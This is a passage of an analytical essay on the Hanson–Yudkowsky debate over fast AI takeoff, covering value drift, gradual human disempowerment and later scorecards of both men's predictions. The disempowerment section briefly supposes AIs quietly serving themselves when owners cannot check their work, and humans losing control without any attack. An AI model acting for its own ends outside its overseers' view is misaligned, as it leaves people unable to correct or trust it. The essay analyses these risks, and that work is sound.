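Hanson also argued, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), that even without AI, people alive today might have to live alongside more powerful descendants with very different values. He assumed that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring a thousand years' worth of change. He had made a similar argument in a 2012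 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*.

In August 2023, Hanson went further in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, arguing that culture has long mattered more than DNA in determining what people pass on. Because AIs learn human habits such as friendship, law and inquiry, he considered them literally our descendants and thought that fighting them for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake. But people can care about their descendants and still object to being killed by them, and what natural selection favours is a poor guide to what anyone should want.

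Carlsmith gave two better replies. Hanson had argued that firms would design AIs to fit into human roles, so the AIs would think roughly like people. Carlsmith thought Hanson was too quick to infer that AIs doing human jobs would have human values, and he doubted that laws would still restrain AIs once they held most of the hard power. He also accepted, for the sake of argument, that human values might drift until they produced a future that people today would find worthless even after careful thought. He argued that this would give people who care about the future a reason to guide human values too, so it wouldn't make AI any less worrying. He shared some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling future minds, but pointed out that almost any future creature, even one that loved suffering, would be glad that nobody had prevented it from existing.

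Others dispute how much human values have drifted. In Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a character called Katja suggests that people still have the same core values, such as happiness, but pursue them by very different means. Another character, Robin, answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness.

The drift argument also weakens Hanson's case for shared institutions. He conceded that if culture changed that fast, it was "far from assured" that older minds could retire in peace and live off their investments. Property rights are part of culture, so if the rest of culture changes by a thousand years' worth in two decades, the laws that protect people may change too.

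### Losing control without an attack

Hanson's argument is mainly about theft and murder. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he acknowledged that people would have other reasons for fear even if everyone kept the peace, such as being outbid by richer parties. He added in April 2023 that AI wealth might grow relative to human wealth, for example if AIs were more patient or productive. If owners could not follow what their AIs were doing, the AIs might also start serving themselves. People could then live comfortably without being "at the center of running our civilization".

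People's share of total wealth could shrink quickly in an economy like the one Hanson forecasts. If total wealth doubled every month and human wealth every two months, people would be 4,096 times richer after two years, but their share of the total would have fallen by the same factor.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a decline could end in catastrophe without any dominant AI or any plan to seize power. In its account, economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A state that gets its money from AI companies, for instance, depends less on its citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. These losses of influence also reinforce one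 another, because companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might eventually be unable to regain influence, or even secure food and shelter.

This argument goes beyond Yudkowsky's because it doesn't require anyone to agree to exclude people. It also challenges Hanson's assumption that the law will keep protecting people who have nothing to offer. That protection could end one exemption at a time, without the open violation that would alarm other AIs.

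Hanson proposed insurance against AI suddenly taking most jobs, which would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of the assets that AIs need. The payouts would replace lost wages, but someone would still have to enforce the policy.

A better answer is that people could use AIs to protect themselves, if the AIs do what their owners ask. The AIs could follow what governments and companies are doing, warn of danger and argue for human interests in court. People would begin with nearly all the property and all the votes, and the change would be slow enough for them to notice. Competition would still push each firm or country to hand over more decisions, but regulation has handled similar pressures before, as with child labour. So the outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* is far from inevitable. But this protection works only if the AIs stay loyal to the people they advise, even when those people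 can no longer check their work or punish them. People would then be relying on the AIs' values, as Yudkowsky said they would have to.

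## How readers scored the debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled the argument, so other people have tried to judge who won. Their answers differ depending on whether they counted votes, weighed the reasoning, or checked years later whose predictions had come true.

### The Jane Street vote

At the Jane Street debate in June 2011, the audience voted before and after the speeches on Yudkowsky's motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would gain unusually large power. Support fell from 45 to 32, and opposition fell from 40 to 33. The moderator, whose words Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in their book, called the tally "highly unscientific" and gave the debate to the opponents. He added that many more people were now undecided, and Hanson replied that this was good because they should be.

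Hanson wrote a few days later that he had "won" (his quotation marks), but that the result probably reflected little on him because contrarians usually win such contests. He had also won a similar vote against Bryan Caplan, in which support for his side rose from 10 to 20 while support for Caplan's fell from 42 to 25.

His caution was justified, because Hanson won only by losing fewer votes at Jane Street, seven to Yudkowsky's thirteen. If the sides had lost those twenty votes in proportion to their size, Yudkowsky would have lost between ten and eleven and Hanson between nine and ten. The victory therefore comes down to two or three people, which could easily be chance. The motion also concerned who would gain from an intelligence explosion, not how fast it would go. Someone who expected a ten-year takeoff could vote for it, and someone who expected three weeks could vote against it if they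 thought everybody would share the gains.

In the same post, Hanson reduced the dispute to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful ones, and answered each:

| Yudkowsky's reason, as Hanson reported it | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Able people marrying each other, or general brain chemistry, could cause this |
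| People make many specific errors in reasoning | Every mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost |
| Humans came to dominate chimpanzees | Humans accumulated culture, and chimpanzees could not copy it |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | Nor can people with low IQs, and nobody thinks their brains have a different architecture |
| The invention of science led to progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, not a new kind of brain |
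| Researchers on general AI concentrate on architecture | Most AI researchers collect small insights |

The audience had ninety minutes to judge claims about intelligence tests, primate evolution and the history of science. Becoming undecided was a sensible response.

### Reviews of the arguments

Kaj Sotala did not name a winner in his summary of the debate, which fills about 55 pages of the book, but he added a few comments of his own. In one, he asked for a more rigorous version of Yudkowsky's contrast between evolution and the formation of stars, because stars also form gradually, out of matter that earlier events left behind.

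The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström reviewed the whole book in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013). He said that he didn't know who was right and that both men might be badly wrong, but through most of the book he was "somewhat more convinced" by Yudkowsky. He thought Hanson mostly extended past trends, while Yudkowsky reasoned from causes about what might happen next. He found the few jumps in growth that Hanson relied on too small a data set, with too little explanation of why the pattern should continue.

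Häggström also had doubts about Yudkowsky. In the book's chapter "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagines two observers who have never seen intelligence arguing about what the newly arrived humans might do. Häggström enjoyed the chapter, but it reminded him of the pseudoscientist's argument that people laughed at Galileo too.

Häggström thought Yudkowsky might not have fully answered Hanson's objection about Douglas Engelbart, whose tools for making better tools never set off an explosion. If writing takes up 2% of research, a better word processor soon stops helping because the other 98% of the work is as slow as before. Häggström asked whether an AI that could do the thinking, say 90% of research, would run into the same problem with the remaining 10%.

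A formula in Sotala's summary helps here, although Häggström thought the summary added very little. Amdahl's law describes how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *n* times faster, the speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With *f* at 0.02, even an infinitely good word processor makes research only 2% faster. With *f* at 0.9, an infinitely fast AI makes it ten times faster. Häggström was right that the AI would hit a limit, but that limit is far higher than the word processor's. To get past it, the AI would have to take over the remaining tenth of the work. A general mind might learn to do that, unlike a word processor, and this is most of Yudkowsky's answer.

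Häggström also discussed a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which both debaters knew well. It shows that two perfectly rational people who start from the same prior beliefs, and who each know the other's estimate of a probability, must end up with the same estimate. Hanson and Yudkowsky knew each other's views and still disagreed. Häggström wasn't convinced that this made at least one of them irrational, because nobody has shown which prior beliefs a rational person ought to start from, and two people who start from different ones can disagree for ever without either making a mistake.

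Caplan sided with Hanson on how superintelligence would arrive, but on Econlib he doubted that it would arrive at all. He argued that clever adults don't become cleverer with time, even if they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. His readers answered both points well. They replied that programmers can rewrite software, while clever adults can't rewrite their brains, and that a process may level off far above human ability.

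Caplan's rule was "I'll believe it when I see it." This rule is safe for someone who can wait without harm, but one reader asked whether Caplan would have applied it to the first atom bomb or fled Hiroshima.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google's DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its predecessors had studied expert games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned by playing against itself, without human games or hand-designed features. It reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version yet.

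In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) called AlphaGo Zero "an element of evidence" for his side, a weaker claim than saying it settled the debate. He stressed that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and the program had improved. As he understood Hanson, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to stop an AI from improving quickly in many fields at once. Hanson had also expected AI to need components from many companies, and AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need them. In about two years, Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far better than any human, without rewriting themselves.

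Hanson replied the same month that he had never denied the existence of simple, general tools. Computers had long sorted lists and fitted lines to data better than people can, and AlphaGo Zero added one more tool. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, in which the many details matter more than the architecture. He doubted that finding any "last" tool would let a team overtake the rest of the world. He acknowledged that neither view was easy to disprove. He also repeated his estimate, which now looks too long, that AI with abilities as broad as the whole economy might take centuries at past rates of progress.

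Hanson's reply is fair for Go. Yudkowsky himself wrote that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can make its own practice games. But if every success counts as one more tool, no single program can be evidence against Hanson's view. A reader proposed a better test, which was whether AI systems would keep getting more capable over many years without getting more complex.

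Language models have partly met that test. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, said that much of the argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models used a simple standard design and a great deal of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs. However, GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, while AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge, which was the point Yudkowsky stressed most.

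Hanson had already used a game-playing program in the same way. In a July 2011 post, he cited Watson, the IBM system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a sign that recent successes came from integrating many small contributions. Each man cited a program that fit his view. Today's leading models have one general design, as AlphaGo Zero did, but they also depend on what people have written, as Watson did.

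How much the Go results should change anyone's mind also depends on how surprising they were. Yudkowsky admitted he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo's progress. He later recalled that expert forecasters had given it a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader found that two forecasting sites had put the chance at 64% and 65% just before the match. Those forecasts don't show what people expected a year earlier, when a win would have seemed less likely. But programs had been closing in on professionals since at least MoGo's win in 2008.

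### The 2023 scorecard

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a long 2023 post on LessWrong, scored the debate more systematically. To limit cherry-picking of the best or worst predictions, the post used a single text, the 2013 book, and gave page numbers. It included only predictions on which strong evidence had arrived since the debate, and mostly ones that seemed to appear several times in the book.

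The scorer asked which man's believers would have been "more surprised by the future". A likelihood ratio is a more exact version of this test. If an event had a 60% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 20% chance on Hanson's, it favours Yudkowsky by three to one. The scorer didn't put numbers on the surprises, and could hardly have done so, because neither man had given probabilities for most of these events.

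| Claim, with Yudkowsky for it and Hanson against | Call in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-written store of everyday facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a small margin |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
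| Human knowledge matters little with the right architecture | Unclear |
| Simple architectures will work across many fields | Unclear, as Yudkowsky may not have predicted it |
| A few big insights will be enough | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson |

The scorer concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", but could see arguments for anything from a draw to a large win for him. The scorer also saw support for Hanson's rule about tested concepts, because economics had correctly led him to expect that AI designs would converge and that rivals would gain from one another's work, while Yudkowsky's reasoning from brains and evolution had misled him about computing power.

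This lesson rests on very few cases, and the two successes are nearly the same one. Hanson's habits also led him to expect emulations before hand-coded AI, and his forecast from growth modes hasn't yet been proved right or wrong. A fairer reading is that economics was a good guide to how firms and researchers treat a useful technology, which is what economists study.

### What later evidence changes

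The judgment on Cyc now looks even more likely to be right. By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. The scorer noted that Cyc still had paying customers, but the most advanced AI systems did not need to import its facts.

The case against Hanson's prediction about emulations has also grown stronger. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and nobody has emulated a human brain. However, the earliest date in Hanson's range for emulation is 2028. His clearer mistake was to accept that hand-coded AI was many decades off. The AI that arrived doesn't match Yudkowsky's expectations either, because engineers train it on data and understand only part of the result. One commenter who preferred Yudkowsky's arguments overall still listed his dismissal of large, simple neural networks among his major mistakes.

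The scorer's judgment that AIs can easily exchange what they have learned drew strong objections. The scorer had pointed out that developers reuse parts of one network in another, attach language models to image models, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. One commenter would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and discard what the old one learned. Another observed that averaging works only if the two networks shared a starting point and their early training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. A third doubted that anyone could teach two models different facts and then easily share both facts between them.

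Others replied that researchers were making progress on joining networks, and that hobbyists were already copying GPT-4's behaviour into smaller models by training them on its answers. One of them thought developers rarely joined two language models because both were trained on much the same text, so joining them would add little. He expected much more transfer between models in the next two or three years.

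Those years have now passed. Yudkowsky turned out to be closer on how models learn and Hanson on whether the gains spread, so each deserves part of the credit.

Hanson's win on shared improvements has held up better. The scorer noted that a better way to build transformers would help with speech, images and text. One commenter thought this misread Yudkowsky, and the complaint has some merit. Yudkowsky was discussing changes that an AI makes to itself, and he wrote that they would "definitely stay put" if AI projects still had completely incompatible designs. They don't, so his conclusion is neither confirmed nor refuted, but he wrongly expected the designs to remain that different.

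### Algorithms and hardware

The two men's predictions differed most clearly on computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave a "rough estimate" that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. He thought a superintelligent designer could manage with much less, and that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was "almost certainly algorithmic". He allowed that a large organisation might build its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start.

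Hanson wrote less about hardware, but in July 2011 he wrote that most AI successes "come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". He gave new architectures only a little credit, and expected superintelligences' abilities to come mainly from content and computing power.

The scorer considered this one of the central trends of the following decade. AlexNet, the image-recognition neural network that started the current boom in 2012, was trained on graphics chips, which let its makers build a far bigger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power developers used to train their systems doubled about every six months, a total increase of about 65,000 times. Someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have found this very strange.

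Several commenters thought the scorer gave algorithms too little credit. One expected that sending modern research papers back to 2008 would help more than sending modern chips, since people had little use for so much computing power until they knew what to run on it. Another pointed out that although finding a good program takes enormous computation, people could already run a language model on a laptop. The reply was that such a model was much worse than GPT-4 and couldn't go on learning, whereas Yudkowsky had described a human-level mind that presumably could.

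Newer figures make the contest closer. If computing power grows three- to fourfold a year, software efficiency grows threefold, and the two effects multiply, software accounts for 44% to 50% of total growth, measured in doublings. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, software's share is 62% to 68%.

These figures support the view that algorithms matter at least as much as hardware, but not the view that hardware is unimportant. Some of the best algorithms seem to help only at large scale, and researchers found them by running large experiments. Hanson still comes out ahead on this question, but by less than he did in 2023.

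Yudkowsky has since argued that researchers use so much computing power only because they aren't clever enough to do without it. This may be true, since nobody knows what the best possible program could do on a 2008 desktop. But a forecast has to consider what actual researchers can do. If they needed enormous hardware to find that program, then what a desktop could run in principle was a poor guide to how AI would arrive.

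### Three harder calls

The scorer thought the answer on human knowledge depended on the AI system. AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's view. But DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game StarCraft II started from human games, and GPT-4 learned from much of what people have written. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 people who worked on the data, more than worked on the architecture.

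A commenter would have given this point to Hanson, because the AI systems people were excited about mostly imitated human experts and produced little new knowledge. The claim about new knowledge is out of date, since partners of Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 to search for software flaws that people had missed. But the leading models still start by learning from human writing. Hanson was right that AI would need to inherit human knowledge. He was less right about the consequences, because that knowledge turned out to be easy to collect. Collecting it didn't take an economy full of specialised suppliers, and a model can absorb in months more than a person could read in a lifetime. Any well-funded rival can collect the same text, though, so having it gives no firm a lasting lead.

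Yudkowsky's strongest claim to have been right concerns simple architectures. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He remembered telling Hanson that people can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", whereas Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many fields. By his account, GPT-3 was simpler and more general than either of them had expected, and Hanson's expectation was further off than his own.

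The scorer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find this argument. In the nearest passage, Yudkowsky says that an AI with humanlike skill at biological research could also learn many other jobs. He is predicting how much an AI could do there, not how simple its design would be. He may have made the argument elsewhere, since the book refers readers to the original posts for the full comments. If he did, he deserves the point, because one model can now write software, solve mathematical problems and attack computer networks.

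Even so, Yudkowsky was assuming that his view and Hanson's differ along a single line. GPT-3's breadth put it even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's was, but it was closer to Hanson's view on the role of human knowledge and computing power.

The last claim is about how many insights AI would need. Yudkowsky told Hanson in 2011 that it might take "about ten", and possibly only one or two important ones. Hanson expected a few large insights and many small ones. The scorer leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter thought the main difference was more computing power. He was willing to bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new ideas beyond GPT-3.

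That deadline has passed too. Open models now do much better than the original GPT-4, but whether their makers needed two ideas or twenty depends on what counts as an idea. The reasoning model could count as one big insight or as a hundred details about how to train a model to think for longer.

### How the score depends on counting

On the five clearer calls, Hanson wins three to two. But the scorer admitted that the call on improvements "mirrors" the one on learned content. Both concern whether AI projects can use one another's work, and Hanson gave the same reason for both, that designs would converge. If they count as one call, the score is tied at two. If they count separately, adding the three harder calls could make the score anything from six to two for Hanson to five to three for Yudkowsky.

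Weighting the predictions by how surprising they were doesn't remove the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cyc's failure was five times as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's, and AI's lead over emulation was 1.5 times as likely. Suppose also that each of the two results about sharing was four times as likely on Hanson's view, and the importance of computing power was six times as likely. Multiplying each side's ratios gives Hanson 96 and Yudkowsky 7.5, a lead of about 13 to 1 for Hanson. If the two results about sharing are really one, his lead falls to about 3 to 1. If the newer figures on algorithms also halve his advantage on computing power, it falls below 2 to 1.

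Whether Cyc works and whether emulations come first have little to do with whether one AI could overtake the world, but sharing and computing power matter a lot. A project can't easily pull ahead if rivals can use its ideas, and it can't easily grow unnoticed in a basement if it needs a building full of chips. Someone who cares mainly about this question should therefore think Hanson did better than the 2–2 score suggests.

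In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2023, one reviewer raised a more basic objection, distinguishing forecasters, who predict the future and write it down, from astrologers, who write things that readers will later take for correct predictions. If people still disagree about whether a prediction came true after the time for checking it, the reviewer wrote, "it might have been astrology the whole time". The scorer had reached a similar conclusion after searching 700 pages for clear predictions, and advised readers to ignore anybody who claims a great track record without pointing to specific predictions. The objection is too harsh on the desktop estimate and the claims about Cyc, which were clear enough to be judged wrong, but it fits the dispute over simple architectures.

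The post shows how easily readers misremember positions. It first gave Hanson's chance of "AI doom" as below 1% and Yudkowsky's as above 99%. A commenter recalled that Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%, and the scorer corrected the text. Hanson's 1% estimate in 2008 was for a sudden takeover by one AI, and he has never thought this was the only way things could go badly.

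None of the eight calls tests foom itself, since all the evidence comes from years in which people did most of the research. The scorecard leaves out a prediction by Yudkowsky that comes closer. In December 2008, according to Sotala's summary for Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he described three courses that AI might take. In the first, researchers who only partly understand minds build an AI that improves itself until its intelligence explodes. In the second, researchers who understand minds very well build an AI that changes itself with mathematical precision. In the third, researchers with partial understanding build an AI that does many tasks well but can't improve itself. This AI already uses enormous hardware, so it can't leap ahead by finding more, and its makers improve it fairly smoothly to about average human ability.

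Yudkowsky considered this smooth course less likely but saw nothing to rule it out. It describes AI between 2012 and the early 2020s well, so those years should count mildly against him. He did rule out smooth progress past human level with no explosion, but nobody can check that yet. AI systems have already passed people at many tasks but still depend on people to direct much of the research that improves them. If AI systems come to do all of that research and progress stays smooth, he will have been wrong by his own test.
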